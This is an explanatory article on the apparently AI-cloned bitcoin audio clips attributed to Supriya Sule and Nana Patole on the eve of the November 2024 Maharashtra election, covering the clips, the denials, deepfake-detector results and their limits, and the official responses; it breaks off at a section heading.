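# The Supriya Sule and Nana Patole Bitcoin Audio Clips in the 2024 Maharashtra Election

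## What did the BJP release on the eve of the vote, and where did it come from?

On the night of 19 November 2024, hours before polling stations opened in the Indian state of Maharashtra, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) posted four audio clips on its official X account. The BJP, which governs India nationally, said the voices belonged to two opposition leaders, Supriya Sule and Nana Patole, along with a senior police officer and an employee of an audit firm. It presented the clips as proof that the two leaders were turning stolen bitcoins into cash for their campaign. Sule and Patole said the voices were not theirs, and within a day fact-checkers reported strong signs of AI generation in three of the four clips.

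Maharashtra voted on 20 November for all 288 seats in its state assembly. The BJP ran in the ruling Mahayuti alliance with Eknath Shinde's Shiv Sena and Ajit Pawar's faction of the Nationalist Congress Party (NCP). The opposing Maha Vikas Aghadi (MVA) united the Congress party with the rival factions of those two parties, Uddhav Thackeray's Shiv Sena (UBT) and Sharad Pawar's NCP (SP). Sule, the member of the national parliament for Baramati, is Sharad Pawar's daughter and Ajit Pawar's cousin. Patole led the Congress in the state.

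### The GainBitcoin case

The allegation grew out of a much older criminal case. GainBitcoin was an alleged Ponzi scheme, meaning one that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Its founder, Amit Bhardwaj, promised investors 10 per cent a month on their bitcoins for 18 months and recruited them through multi-level marketing. According to ThePrint's *As CBI probes Rs 6,600-cr crypto ‘scam’*, the Enforcement Directorate (ED), the federal agency that investigates money laundering, alleged that the scheme took in 80,000 bitcoins, worth Rs 6,606 crore in November 2017. A crore is ten million, so the sum was about a billion US dollars at the time. Inc42's *What’s Brewing In The INR 90,000 Cr GainBitcoin Scam Case* gave a far higher figure of more than 385,000 bitcoins across GainBitcoin and associated schemes.

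Police in Delhi and Maharashtra opened cases in January 2018, and police from the Maharashtra city of Pune arrested Bhardwaj that April. He died in 2022. Pune Police hired two outside experts to help collect technical evidence and seize the cryptocurrency: Ravindranath Patil, a former Indian Police Service (IPS) officer who then worked for the auditing company KPMG, and Pankaj Ghode, of the Pune-based Global Blockchain Foundation.

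In March 2022 the same police force arrested them both. ThePrint's *Crypto currency fraud* reported at the time that police alleged Patil had moved cryptocurrency from the wallets under investigation into his own, and Ghode had given investigators doctored screenshots. Inc42 reported that Patil had allegedly stolen 237 bitcoins and Ghode 900, and that police had recovered only about Rs 6 crore worth. The charge sheet ran to 4,400 pages, according to Outlook Business' *Pune Police Charges Ex-IPS Officer, Cyber Expert In Crypto Crime, Bitcoin Falls*. Patil spent about 14 months in jail, and by 2024 he was practising as an advocate in the Bombay High Court.

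Gaurav Mehta lived in Raipur, Chhattisgarh, and worked for an audit firm named Sarathi Associates. Pune Police brought him in as a forensic expert for the investigation of Patil and Ghode. According to ThePrint, his report formed the basis of the criminal case against Patil. When Patil announced in November 2024 that he had incriminating voice notes, he said the sender was Mehta, whose work had helped put him in prison.

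### Patil's account of the voice notes

According to The Week's *Bitcoin misappropriation allegation Ex-IPS officer writes to EC seeking probe*, Patil told the news agency PTI that on 17 November he began to get frantic calls on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, from a number that turned out to be Mehta's. In an interview reported in Republic World's *Ex-Pune IPS Drops Bitcoin 'Bomb' On Eve Of Maharashtra Polls* (2024), he said the calls went on for four or five hours before he answered.

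According to Patil, Mehta then told him that Bhardwaj had been carrying a hardware wallet, a small device that stores the keys to cryptocurrency, when police arrested him in 2018. In this account, Amitabh Gupta, Pune's police commissioner when Patil went to jail, had replaced it with another, so Gupta and his team were the real thieves and Patil and Ghode had taken the blame. Patil also named Bhagyashree Navtake, the deputy commissioner then in charge of cybercrime. He said Mehta told him that bitcoins worth Rs 150 crore had already gone, that several hundred crore remained, and that the cash had paid for campaigning in the national election earlier in 2024 and was now paying for the state one. Mehta sent the voice notes to back this up.

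Two BJP spokesmen gave accounts that differed from Patil's and from each other. The Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Elections 2024* (2024) reports that Sudhanshu Trivedi described a "dealer" who approached a former police officer with a proposal to turn bitcoins into cash. The officer refused, the dealer said that "big people" were involved, and when the officer doubted him the dealer sent the clips. Sambit Patra said instead that Mehta had decided to go public because he feared for his life after cashing bitcoins for opposition leaders (The Week, 2024). These accounts are hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with each other and with Patil's, in which Mehta confessed to a frame-up. All three come from Patil or the BJP rather than from Mehta himself, and none explains how the files passed from Patil to the party.

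Patil also had a stake in the story, because Mehta's account, if true, cleared him. That is a reason to be cautious about his word, but it isn't evidence that he made the recordings or knew they were false. He said he was willing to appear as a witness, and he asked for a federal investigation.

### The night of 19 November and polling day

The BJP had itself faced an accusation about money that Tuesday. Workers of a smaller party, the Bahujan Vikas Aghadi, had gathered at a hotel in Virar, north of Mumbai, where the BJP leader Vinod Tawde was meeting party workers. They accused the BJP of handing out cash. Tawde denied it and asked for an impartial inquiry.

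Patil's claims came out that evening through the news agency ANI and an interview with Arnab Goswami, the editor-in-chief of Republic TV. Republic World's article on the interview is timestamped 10.37 pm and 11.48 pm. Newslaundry's *BJP posts fake AI audio clips of Sule and Patole* puts the BJP's first post at 10.58 pm, so if the Republic World article first appeared at the earlier time, Patil's claims were public about twenty minutes before that post. Trivedi played the material at a late-evening press conference in New Delhi, and reports of it were online before midnight.

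Sule issued a denial almost as quickly. A second article, Republic World's *BJP Plays Alleged Audio Tapes Of Supriya Sule, Nana Patole* (2024), is timestamped 11.44 pm and 12.22 am and includes both a list of the clips and her denial. Tawde shared the Sule and Patole recordings on X. He called on the Election Commission, which runs Indian elections, to take "immediate action" against the MVA leaders based on the audio and chats, and wrote that the people of Maharashtra would answer in the next day's vote.

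On Wednesday morning, with polling under way, Patra held another press conference. He cited a Signal chat and extended the accusation to the Congress leaders Sonia and Rahul Gandhi, according to ANI (2024). He said the money involved so far came to Rs 235 crore and that the opposition had used such funds in previous elections.

Television spread the clips much further. The News Minute's *‘Bitcoin bomb’*, a review of the coverage, found that national channels played them on a loop while anchors told viewers that they could not verify them. Aaj Tak and Times Now used phrases like "bitcoin bomb" and "bitcoin bombshell". On Republic, Goswami reasonably asked why Sule would leave such evidence in voice notes, then suggested that her series of posts on X might be a sign of guilt. India Today aired the recordings on several shows. Its fact-checking unit published a story at around 6 pm on polling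 day that found at least three of them to be AI-generated, but its anchors discussed this finding only after voting had ended. Republic replied to the review that it had made clear, on air and in writing, that it had not verified the BJP's allegations.

It is not known how many people heard the clips before they voted. Vasudha (2024) wrote in *Maharashtra Polls*, on the fact-checking site Newschecker, that the Sule audio had "spread like wildfire" on social media, but gave no view counts. The News Minute gave no audience figures either. Even view counts for the BJP's posts would leave out people who heard the clips on television or from other accounts.

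### The four clips

Outlets numbered the clips in different orders, so it is easier to name each after its supposed speaker.

The Sule clip drew the most attention. *Audio clips of Sule & Patole shared by BJP likely AI-generated* (Baruah, 2024), published by the fact-checking site Logically Facts, describes it as four recordings of a female voice addressing someone called Gaurav. In Vasudha's transcript, the longest, the speaker begins "Boss Gaurav what's happening" and complains that nobody is responding to her. She says that Gupta has vanished and is saying Gaurav has all the bitcoins and the cash. She tells Gaurav to cash out the bitcoins because prices are good and the elections will need substantial funds. She also tells him not to worry about inquiries: "Once we are in power, we'll handle them." Vasudha does not name the language, though the wording reads more like spoken English than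 a translation.

The Patole clip lasts five seconds, according to the fact-checking site BOOM (2024), and is in Marathi, the state's main language. A male voice asks, "Amitabh, what happened to the money I had asked for yesterday?" The BJP described this as Patole pressing Gupta for money. BOOM summarised the clip as an alleged threat to make Gupta convert bitcoin into cash, but the sentence Baruah quotes mentions neither bitcoin nor an election. The clip is weak evidence unless the listener already accepts the other three.

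In the Mehta clip, a man who is supposedly Mehta reassures a "sir", supposedly Gupta, about the bitcoin transactions. He says they went through four crypto wallets held in the names of Patil and Ghode, so if anyone investigates, those two will be caught and "no one can trace it back to us". This is almost the same defence Patil had been making since his arrest, but here it supposedly comes from Mehta, the expert whose report had incriminated him. A real conspirator might have said this, but it is also what a forger who knew the 2022 case would have written.

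In the Gupta clip, the supposed commissioner gives Gaurav orders in four voice notes. He wants large amounts of cash in exchange for bitcoins. *Supriya Sule and Nana Patole involved in alleged Bitcoin scam* (Alam, 2024) reports that this included Rs 50 crore for delivery in Dubai the following week. The speaker also mentions people named Lakshmi, Vinod and Bhagyashri (Navtake's first name). Neither BOOM nor Baruah gives the length of the Gupta, Sule or Mehta clips.

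Patil told PTI that he had ten voice notes and told Republic TV that he had 11 or 12. The count of ten would fit the BJP's four posts if two of the clips are single recordings, since the Sule and Gupta clips hold four recordings each. The contents match less closely. Patil spoke of three notes from Sule, but her clip has four recordings. He also listed Navtake among the people on his audio files, but the BJP attributed none of its clips to her.

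The party also released screenshots of what it said were Signal chats between Mehta and Patil. Patra relied on a chat, rather than a recording, to link the Gandhis to the allegations. But screenshots are easy to fabricate, and even a real chat would show only what Mehta told Patil.

### The denials

The Week listed five questions that Trivedi put to Sule. He asked whether she had traded in bitcoins, whether a dealer had been in contact with Mehta and Gupta, whether a chat was hers, whom she meant in it if it was, and whether the voices in the recordings were hers. In that list the chat is on WhatsApp, but Republic World and ANI said the BJP's chats were on Signal.

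Sule denied all of it. "It is not my voice in that audio clip. Anyone can check," she told reporters after voting in Baramati. She said journalists had sent her the recordings the day before and she had immediately called the Pune police commissioner. She also said she did not know Gaurav Mehta, according to a PTI report in The Week, *ED records statement of audit company employee in Bitcoin scam* (2024). She offered to debate any BJP representative in public, at a time and place the party chose, and began legal action against Trivedi. Her cousin Ajit Pawar, who opposed her party in the election, said he recognised her voice.

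Patole also flatly denied that the voice was his, saying that even Prime Minister Narendra Modi would recognise his voice. *As Maharashtra Witnesses Political Row Over ‘Bitcoin Exposé’* (Vasudha, 2024) quotes him as adding that he was a farmer who did not understand bitcoin. He accused the BJP on X of smearing him and his party on the eve of polling, and he threatened to sue news organisations that kept repeating the story.

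His colleague Balasaheb Thorat, who led the Congress in the state legislature, went further and accused the BJP of recruiting Patil, who was facing criminal charges, to make false allegations because it expected to lose. Patra denied that his party was behind a conspiracy. In remarks carried by The Hitavada's *BITCOIN ROW* (2024), he said that the suspected fraud was years old and that the investigation would reveal the parts Sule and Patole had played in it.

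## Were the recordings made with AI?

AI very probably generated the clips attributed to Sule, Mehta and Gupta. It is unclear whether AI generated the fourth, attributed to Patole, because it lasts five seconds and tests on it were inconclusive or contradicted each other. The evidence comes from both detection programs and people who listened to the clips. A program's score of 100 per cent does not mean certainty, and several fact-checks that agree may all depend on one set of tests.

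### Two ways to clone a voice

A voice clone is synthetic speech that AI makes to sound like a particular person. In text-to-speech, a common method, the user types the words and supplies a sample of the target's voice, which is easy to find on YouTube for a politician. The program converts the text into a sequence of speech sounds and the voice sample into a list of numbers that captures what is distinctive about the voice. A neural network uses both to predict a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech should have at each frequency over time. A second network, called a vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound. The user needs little expertise. An earlier BOOM article described a free version on Google Colab, a service for running code online, in which the user installed some software, entered a prompt and uploaded the voice to copy.

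Voice conversion, which DW's *Fact check* on a supposed recording of JD Vance calls speech-to-speech synthesis, starts with someone speaking the lines instead of with text. The program separates the words and pitch movement from the speaker's voice quality, then rebuilds the speech with the target's voice quality. One widely used version, Retrieval-based Voice Conversion (RVC), keeps an index of features from the target's real speech. For each moment of the new performance, it finds the closest entries and blends them in before generating the sound. The converted speech keeps the performer's timing, pronunciation and much of their accent.

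This affects how to interpret the oddities that listeners noticed. A text-to-speech program has to infer a name's pronunciation from its spelling, and one trained mostly on English will often mispronounce Indian names. It also has to generate its own pauses and emphasis. In voice conversion, the performer supplies the pronunciation, pauses and emphasis, so a competent Indian speaker should leave few such faults. But if a forger runs text-to-speech output through a voice converter, the faults carry over.

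### How a detector arrives at a score

Developers train a detector on recordings they know to be genuine and others they know to be synthetic. *Audio Spoof Detection for Indian setting* (Singh, 2025) reports that one standard English training set, ASVspoof 2019, contains 2,580 genuine utterances and 22,800 fake ones. A neural network receives each recording, as a raw waveform or as measurements of its frequencies, and outputs a number. Training adjusts the network until fakes tend to get high numbers and genuine speech low ones. The network may learn to detect faint patterns that a vocoder leaves in synthetic speech, but it may just as easily learn incidental differences in how the recordings were collected, such as which microphones were used for the genuine speech.

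Many detectors cut a new clip into segments of a few seconds, score each one and combine the results. The final score measures how closely the clip resembles the synthetic speech the detector was trained on. Some tools reverse the scale. Hiya, a US voice-security company, reports a percentage "match with live human markers", so a low figure points to AI.

### The results for each clip

Most of the published results came from the Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU), a shared service of India's Misinformation Combat Alliance that tests suspect media for member fact-checkers and the public. Its head, Pamposh Raina, described the procedure in *Year of elections* (2024). People send files through WhatsApp, and staff run several detection tools on those they suspect involve AI. If at least three tools indicate manipulation, the unit asks its forensic partners to analyse the file and then publishes a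 report.

The DAU tested the BJP's clips with Hive, Hiya, TrueMedia and DeepFake-o-meter. Three clips reached the three-tool mark, but the fact-checks that relied on the DAU give only the tools' output, with no analysis from the DAU's forensic partners. The Quint's *BJP Shares AI Audio Clips of Amitabh Gupta, Sule, Patole* adds its own tests, along with results from ConTrails AI, a Bengaluru start-up with its own detection software. A dash in the table means the fact-checks give no result.

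| Clip | TrueMedia | Hiya: match with live speech | Hive | DeepFake-o-meter: likelihood of AI | ConTrails AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sule | Substantial evidence of manipulation; component scores of 100%, 97% and 95% | 3% | AI highly likely | 99.8%, 100%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 96.0% | AI or manipulated, high confidence |
| Mehta | Substantial evidence of manipulation; 100% | 14% | AI highly likely | – | AI or manipulated, high confidence |
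| Gupta | Substantial evidence of manipulation; 100% | 4% | AI highly likely | – | AI or manipulated, high confidence |
| Patole | Little evidence of manipulation | 71% | Conflicting reports | – | – |

Each of the five DeepFake-o-meter figures comes from a separate classifier. TrueMedia's three figures for the Sule clip come from components that check for AI-generated audio, signs of authenticity and voice spoofing.

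Far fewer people tested the clips than wrote about them. Baruah at Logically Facts and Alam at the fact-checking site NewsMeter both took their tool results from the DAU. BOOM ran TrueMedia itself on all four clips and also cited the DAU, which had used TrueMedia too. Vasudha at Newschecker relied on the DAU for the Sule, Mehta and Gupta clips, and reported running several tools on the Patole clip without a conclusive result. NDTV's *Fact Check* has the same text as The Quint's article, and The Wire reprinted BOOM's. The Quint ran TrueMedia and Hive itself, but the DAU had already used both, so The Quint's main new evidence was the ConTrails report.

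Oneindia's *AI Voice Cloning Suspected In Leaked Audio Clips Involving Supriya Sule* reports that India Today separately tried three public tools, including Hiya's free browser extension, and later published an analysis by Hiya's experts. The experts divided three of the files into four-second chunks, many of which received low probabilities of being real. They also found pauses that suggested someone had joined several AI-generated segments together, perhaps to cut out mispronunciations. They took unnatural variation in the same speaker's voice as a sign that the forger had used different samples of it.

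This finding goes well beyond a browser extension's score, but it comes from a company whose detector the DAU had already used. The Sule and Gupta clips each contain four recordings, so even genuine voice notes would show breaks and some change of sound between notes. The finding is stronger evidence if the joins fell inside single sentences, as the experts' explanation implies.

The results for the Patole clip conflict. BOOM and Baruah report little evidence of manipulation, while Alam describes TrueMedia's result as undecided and says Hiya found a 71 per cent match with human voices. The Quint reports that Hive identified a clone, that Hiya found AI and that the DAU's tools found manipulation with high confidence. TrueMedia apparently rated the clip fake when The Quint uploaded it as a video, then found little evidence of manipulation in the audio file. Either some results were reported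 under the wrong clip or the tools gave inconsistent results. In either case, The Quint's conclusion that all four clips were fake goes further than the evidence for this one.

### Why 99 per cent is not a probability

The chance that a flagged clip is fake depends on the detector's score, how often the detector flags genuine speech, and how common fakes are among the clips it receives. In a hypothetical example, fact-checkers receive 1,000 suspicious clips, of which 200 are fake and 800 are genuine. The detector flags clips that score above 95, which includes 90 per cent of the fakes and 10 per cent of the genuine clips. It flags 180 fakes and 80 genuine recordings, so a flagged clip has a 69 per cent chance of being fake (180 out of 260). If half of the 1,000 clips were fake, that chance would be 90 per cent.

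A second detector, B, has the same error rates. If its mistakes are independent of A's, it will also flag 162 of those 180 fakes and 8 of those 80 genuine clips, so a clip that both detectors flag has a 95 per cent chance of being fake. But if the two were trained on similar recordings and make mistakes on the same kinds of audio, B might flag 171 of the fakes and 40 of the genuine clips. The chance would then be only 81 per cent. If B were identical to A, it would stay at 69 per cent.

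The tools in this case overlapped. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study by TrueMedia staff and outside researchers, lists Hive and Hiya among TrueMedia's partner companies. TrueMedia's verdict may therefore have included results from their software, so matching results from TrueMedia, Hive and Hiya should not count as three independent findings. ConTrails' result adds more evidence because it used its own technology, although that technology may have been trained on the same public datasets as the other tools.

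### How detectors perform on real-world audio

Chandra and colleagues also tested three open-source detectors on the kind of audio that fact-checkers receive. They collected 56.5 hours of audio, in 42 languages, that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, and sorted it into real and fake. All three detectors had done almost perfectly on older academic tests. The researchers measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine clip, where 0.5 is guessing. On the new audio, one detector fell from 1.00 to 0.43, another from 0.99 to 0.53, and the third, which labelled everything fake, from 1.00 to 0.58.

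That result matters most for DeepFake-o-meter, which runs open-source research models. The University at Buffalo warns on its *DeepFake-o-meter* page that these models "may not always produce accurate or consistent results". When the German broadcaster DW tried the platform in August 2025, its six audio models' scores for the same recording sometimes ranged from 0.1 to 99 per cent, according to DW's *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test*. By comparison, the Sule clip's five scores, all between 77.7 and 100, are unusually consistent. This is evidence that the clip was made with AI, though only modest evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

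Commercial detectors did better. The best one Chandra and colleagues tried on audio was right 89 per cent of the time and caught 84 per cent of the fakes, and their figures imply that it wrongly flagged about one genuine recording in fifteen. These results probably overstate its accuracy. When the team couldn't trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed and they could hear something wrong with it, which biased the labels towards the detectors' results. They also didn't say which detector got which score, so readers can't look up Hive's or Hiya's result. In DW's much smaller test, Hiya was right on four of ten clips, wrong on three and inconclusive on three.

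The Patole clip is in Marathi, and the DAU told fact-checkers that its tools had too little training in the language. Singh gives some support for this. One open detector was right on 51.7 per cent of Marathi samples, which is close to chance, and on 83.2 per cent of English ones. But it was right on every Croatian and Latvian sample, and the three smaller languages had only 1,000 samples each, so an unfamiliar language doesn't always reduce accuracy. Accent can matter too. Kumar, Verma and More (2025), in *IndieFake Dataset*, argue that detectors trained on existing collections struggle in South Asian settings, and they recorded 50 Indian speakers of English to help address this. Their work is relevant to the Sule clip, which seems to be in English. Work on Marathi is recent. *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM* (2026) includes it in a collection for detecting synthetic speech in Indian languages.

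BOOM called five seconds too short for an accurate result. Biometric Update's *Deepfake detection firms buy, build and buddy-up to combat growing threat* reports Hiya's sales claim that 1.5 seconds is enough. Both can be true in a sense. A detector can produce a score from a second or two of speech, but a five-second clip contains only one full four-second segment. If the detector misjudges that segment, it has almost nothing else to correct the error. A longer clip gives it many segments to compare.

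Messaging apps and social networks compress audio by discarding detail that listeners barely notice, which may include the traces of a vocoder. DW therefore advises journalists to find the original file or the earliest high-quality upload. The fact-checkers used clips the BJP had posted on X, after the files had supposedly already been sent through Signal. Compression can hide a fake, but it can also cause a detector trained on clean speech to flag a genuine recording.

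For the Sule, Mehta and Gupta clips, the greater concern is that detectors may have mistaken genuine speech for fake. In Singh's tests, detectors got worse at recognising genuine speech on every collection that differed from their training data. Noisy, compressed Indian speech might therefore cause several tools to make the same mistake at once. But the Patole clip came from the same source and through the same channels, and most of the reported results did not label it fake, so the tools were at least not flagging everything the BJP had posted.

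Detectors still have these weaknesses. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites audits of commercial tools that found the same drop in performance on real political deepfakes. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) finds that the standard test collections lack speech from several of the latest generators. The missing generators matter less here, since the clips date from 2024 and developers have had two years to learn from the generators of that time. A new test of the original files could be more informative than the hurried tests on polling day.

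### What the fact-checkers heard

The fact-checkers also found evidence by listening to the clips, without relying on a detector. In the Sule clip, Baruah noticed unnatural pauses between words and a robotic voice, and Vasudha noticed that it lacked both breaths and natural changes of pitch. Baruah also called the Mehta clip robotic, because it lacked the pauses people normally leave between sentences. This evidence is fairly open to interpretation, since both too many pauses and too few count as signs of AI. Someone reading from notes can also sound flat.

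The odd pronunciation in the Gupta clip is much harder to explain if the recording is real. Baruah, Vasudha and Alam all heard common Indian names pronounced strangely, including "Lakshmi" and "Bhagyashri", and The Quint added "Gaurav". Bhagyashri was the first name of Gupta's deputy in Pune. Gupta could have sounded tired or stilted in a real voice note, but he would hardly have mispronounced her name. A text-to-speech program with little training in Indian names could easily make that mistake. ConTrails found similar mispronunciations of "Gupta" and "Aditi" in the Sule clip.

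### Did the voices match?

People also disagreed about whether the recordings sounded like the people named in them. BOOM compared the Sule clip with her 2023 interview on the podcast *Unfiltered by Samdish*, the Patole clip with an interview from the day before the vote, and the Gupta clip with one from March 2024, and thought none of the voices matched. Alam, Baruah and The Quint made their own comparisons and agreed, and Baruah noted that the accents differed for Patole and Gupta. None of them reported a comparison for Mehta, who was not a public figure. The comparisons were informal, and the journalists who made them knew which recording was under suspicion.

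The ConTrails report on the Sule clip, prepared for The Quint, judged the clip a forgery but said that the audio matched Sule's voice and tone. The Quint published this verdict alongside its own judgment that the voice was not like Sule's. ConTrails inferred from the resemblance that the forger had mostly used RVC, but this inference is shaky because a good text-to-speech clone also copies the target's voice. The mispronounced names fit text-to-speech better, unless the forger used it to make the speech and then a converter such as RVC to change the voice.

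Two leaders of the ruling Mahayuti alliance also heard a resemblance. Baruah reports that Ajit Pawar, then a deputy chief minister, said he recognised the voices of his cousin Sule and a former colleague from their tone, and promised an inquiry. Devendra Fadnavis, the BJP's deputy chief minister, called the voice similar. Both men had an obvious interest in the clips being genuine, but Pawar has known Sule all her life and may be a better judge of whether a recording sounds like her than a journalist who hosts a podcast.

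But that question can't settle whether the recording is real. A cloning program learns from the target's speech to reproduce the features by which people recognise her, so a good clone and a genuine recording should both sound like Sule to her cousin. Software that compares voices can have the same problem, since it measures many of the same features. A mismatch is more useful, because a genuine recording ought to resemble its speaker. But a poor microphone or heavy compression can change a voice, and a mismatch doesn't by itself point to AI, because a human impersonator would produce one too. When Chandra and colleagues sorted their recordings, they decided that they couldn't tell a skilled impersonator from AI by ear alone. For the BJP's clips, the mispronounced names and the detectors' results are therefore better evidence than anyone's opinion of the likeness.

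## What did the police, federal agencies and Election Commission do?

The fact-checkers could test only the copies of the clips that the BJP had posted on X, but police and federal investigators had the power to seize phones and computers, look for the original files and question the people who had handled them. Two federal agencies questioned Gaurav Mehta within two days, and one searched his home, but this was part of the old GainBitcoin investigation. Two years later there is no published forensic report on the clips, no known criminal charge over them and no public sign that the Election Commission acted.

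### The complaints

Sule, Patole's party and Patil all took formal steps within about a day of the BJP's posts.

| Who acted | Document | Sent to | Against | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sule | Complaint | Election Commission and state cyber police | Mehta and Patil | An FIR and an investigation |
| Sule | Criminal defamation notice | Trivedi and, in one report, Patil | The recipients | Not reported |
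| Ravi Prakash Jadhav, for Patole | Complaint | Election Commission and cyber crime police | Patil and the BJP | A criminal case and arrests |
| Patil | Complaint by email | Election Commission | Sule and Patole, with claims about Mehta | An urgent investigation of bitcoin money in elections |

Sule posted a copy of her complaint on X. According to Baruah, it described the imitation of her voice as an attempt to "add fake credibility" to Mehta and Patil's allegations. NewsX quotes her as saying that she called her lawyers after BJP spokesman Trivedi's press conference and sent him a notice the next morning. Joshi and Sharan (2024) report in *Sule, Patole clips on bitcoin scam, AI-generated* that Patil also received a notice.

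Jadhav is a lawyer and a general secretary of the Maharashtra Congress. Deccan Chronicle's *Sule, Patole initiate legal action against BJP's bitcoin fraud accusation* (2024) reports that his complaint was against Patil and the BJP. ANI's *Bitcoin cash for votes row* (2024) reports that he called the audio an AI fake and the affair a conspiracy by the BJP and its "IT cell", which runs the party's online campaigns.

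Patil wanted the Commission to investigate the money rather than the recordings. According to The Week, his email repeated his claims about campaign money more cautiously, describing them as what "appears" from chat messages he said he had. He also said he had found documents showing that someone had stolen a cryptocurrency wallet mentioned in the charge sheet against him. He planned to ask the High Court to order an investigation by the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), a federal agency. There is no public record of whether he did.

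### Was there an FIR?

Politicians and journalists confused several steps that are separate under Indian law. Anyone can send the police a complaint, but a criminal case formally opens only when the police register a First Information Report (FIR). They must register one if the complaint describes an offence for which they can arrest someone without a warrant, though for some moderately serious offences they can first take up to 14 days to check the facts. A legal notice is only a lawyer's letter, which usually demands an apology and threatens court action. Police can't open a defamation case on their own, so the person defamed has to complain to a magistrate or sue for damages in a civil court.

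Patole told reporters on polling day, "We have given a legal notice and filed an FIR." According to Baruah, he said the FIR was against Trivedi and others. Patole was probably referring to Jadhav's complaint, as politicians in India often say they have "filed an FIR" when they have only complained to the police. ANI's article calls Jadhav's document a complaint, and Jadhav was still demanding that the police book those responsible, which they do by registering an FIR. None of the reports gives an FIR number or the sections of law involved, though the police may have registered an FIR that no outlet reported in detail.

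Pune's police commissioner, Amitesh Kumar, confirmed to ThePrint that Sule had complained online, and said officers were verifying the facts before deciding whether to open a criminal case. So as of 20 November, Pune Police had not yet registered an FIR. No later decision is public.

It is also unclear which offences the police would have listed. Jadhav named the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's penal code since July 2024, and the Information Technology Act. The penal code makes it an offence to publish a false statement about a candidate's conduct in order to affect an election. This could cover the clip of Patole, who was standing for the assembly, but would be harder to apply to the clip of Sule, who wasn't a candidate. The offence also requires that the publisher didn't believe the statement was true, and the penalty is only a fine. Forging an electronic record to damage someone's reputation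 carries up to three years in prison, but for that charge the police would have had to find out who made the clips.

Reports of the defamation action are just as inconsistent. NDTV's *Supriya Sule Denies ‘Bitcoin Fraud’ Charges, Files Defamation Case Against Sudhanshu Trivedi* refers to a "case" in its headline but quotes a statement in which Sule mentions only a notice. Lokmat Times' *Maharashtra Bitcoin Scam* (2024) quotes her as saying "I have filed a defamation case and a criminal case." Her longer statement, in which she described calling her lawyers and sending a notice that morning, is more specific and more likely to be accurate.

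No published report shows that either leader took the matter to court. The time limit for criminal defamation is three years, so in principle both could still prosecute until November 2027. The one-year limit for a civil suit has passed. In September 2025, Patole lost an unrelated defamation suit that he had brought in 2022 against Rashmi Shukla, who was head of the state police by the time of the ruling (The Hitavada, *Court rejects MP Nana Patole’s Rs 500 crore defamation suit*, 2025).

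### The search in Raipur

ED officers searched Mehta's home in Raipur on Wednesday, while Maharashtra was voting. According to The Free Press Journal's *ED, CBI Intensify Probe Into Alleged Bitcoin Scam*, a deputy director led the search with four assistant directors, and it ended on Thursday morning. The officers recorded a statement from Mehta and took a pen drive, three hard disks and documents, including three sets of software design documents.

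The newspaper's unnamed sources suggested that the evidence also included voice recordings, chat logs and "original call tapes". If so, the ED may hold much better material than the fact-checkers had. But the sources described it before any forensic examination, and a recording on Mehta's disk could be a message he had received, a copy of something from the internet or a file he had made himself. An examiner could use file dates, the messaging app's records and any traces of voice-cloning software to try to tell these apart. The ED team sent the material to the agency's Mumbai office for digital forensic analysis, and specialists in Ahmedabad or Chandigarh might then examine it more closely.

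The CBI summoned Mehta on the day of the search and questioned him on Thursday, 21 November. Its officers asked about the tapes, his supposed part in the bitcoin transactions and documents on alleged cryptocurrency investments, according to ETV Bharat's *Gain Bitcoin Ponzi 'Scam'* (2024). They also asked whether he had shared the voice notes and, if so, for details of them. Patil's account depends on the answer, since he said Mehta had sent him the files. Officials didn't reveal his answer, and no public statement from Mehta on the voice notes is known.

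### An investigation that was already under way

The ED and the CBI were both working on cases that predated the clips. The ED opened its money-laundering case in April 2018, filed charge sheets in June 2019 and February 2024, and arrested three people in 2023. In December 2023 the Supreme Court transferred the GainBitcoin cases from police forces around the country to the CBI. The Week reports that there were at least ten FIRs and that the court allowed the CBI to merge them and to investigate further even where local police had already filed charges. The CBI registered its own case in October 2024, a month before the BJP's posts. ETV Bharat reports that there were three CBI cases in October.

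The clips affected what the agencies did next. The CBI called Mehta in after his name came up in them, and ED officials said they had widened their investigation to cover his and some others' "links" with politicians and bureaucrats. But neither agency announced an inquiry into who had made the recordings. The ED was looking for the proceeds of a fraud, and it would have had reason to question a man supposedly holding stolen bitcoins whether or not the clips were genuine. The search is therefore poor evidence either that the clips were real or that the government suspected a forgery.

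The GainBitcoin investigation has continued since then. In February 2025 the CBI searched 60 locations in cities including Delhi, Pune and Bengaluru, according to Rediff Money's *CBI Raids in Rs 6,600 Crore GainBitcoin Scam* (2025). In March 2026 it arrested Ayush Varshney, co-founder and chief technology officer of Darwin Labs. The Free Press Journal describes the case as criminal conspiracy and cheating over the original investments.

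The ED meanwhile pursued the businessman Raj Kundra, alleging that he received 285 bitcoins from the scheme's founder to set up a mining operation in Ukraine. Prokerala's *Bombay High Court issues notice to ED* (2026) reports that the agency filed a supplementary complaint against him in September 2025 and that a special court accepted it for trial on 5 January 2026. Kundra argues that the court skipped a mandatory step. *Bombay High Court Issues Notice On Raj Kundra's Plea Challenging Summons* (Benwal, 2026) reports that the High Court asked the ED to respond on 28 July. These steps all concern the original fraud, and none is a known charge over the clips or bitcoin money in the 2024 campaigns.

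No results from the planned forensic analysis are public either. The ED may have finished it and kept the findings for a trial, or it may never have examined the audio. The lack of public results isn't evidence for either side's account of the recordings.

There is no public record of a state government inquiry into the clips. Ajit Pawar had promised one, and Devendra Fadnavis, who became chief minister in December 2024, had called the affair "a matter of national security" and said he hoped for an investigation.

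His government moved much faster in October 2026, when another disputed recording appeared. Manoj Jarange Patil, an activist who campaigns for job and education quotas for the Maratha community, released audio containing a claim that he had received Rs 500 crore through Shrikant Shinde, a member of parliament and Eknath Shinde's son. Prokerala's *Maha* (2026) reports that Mumbai Police formed a special team within hours of Fadnavis's instructions. The team was to test whether the audio was authentic, trace its source and identify every voice. Leaders of the ruling parties and Jarange Patil had all asked for an investigation. Sule and Jadhav had also asked the police to investigate in 2024.

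### The election rules that night

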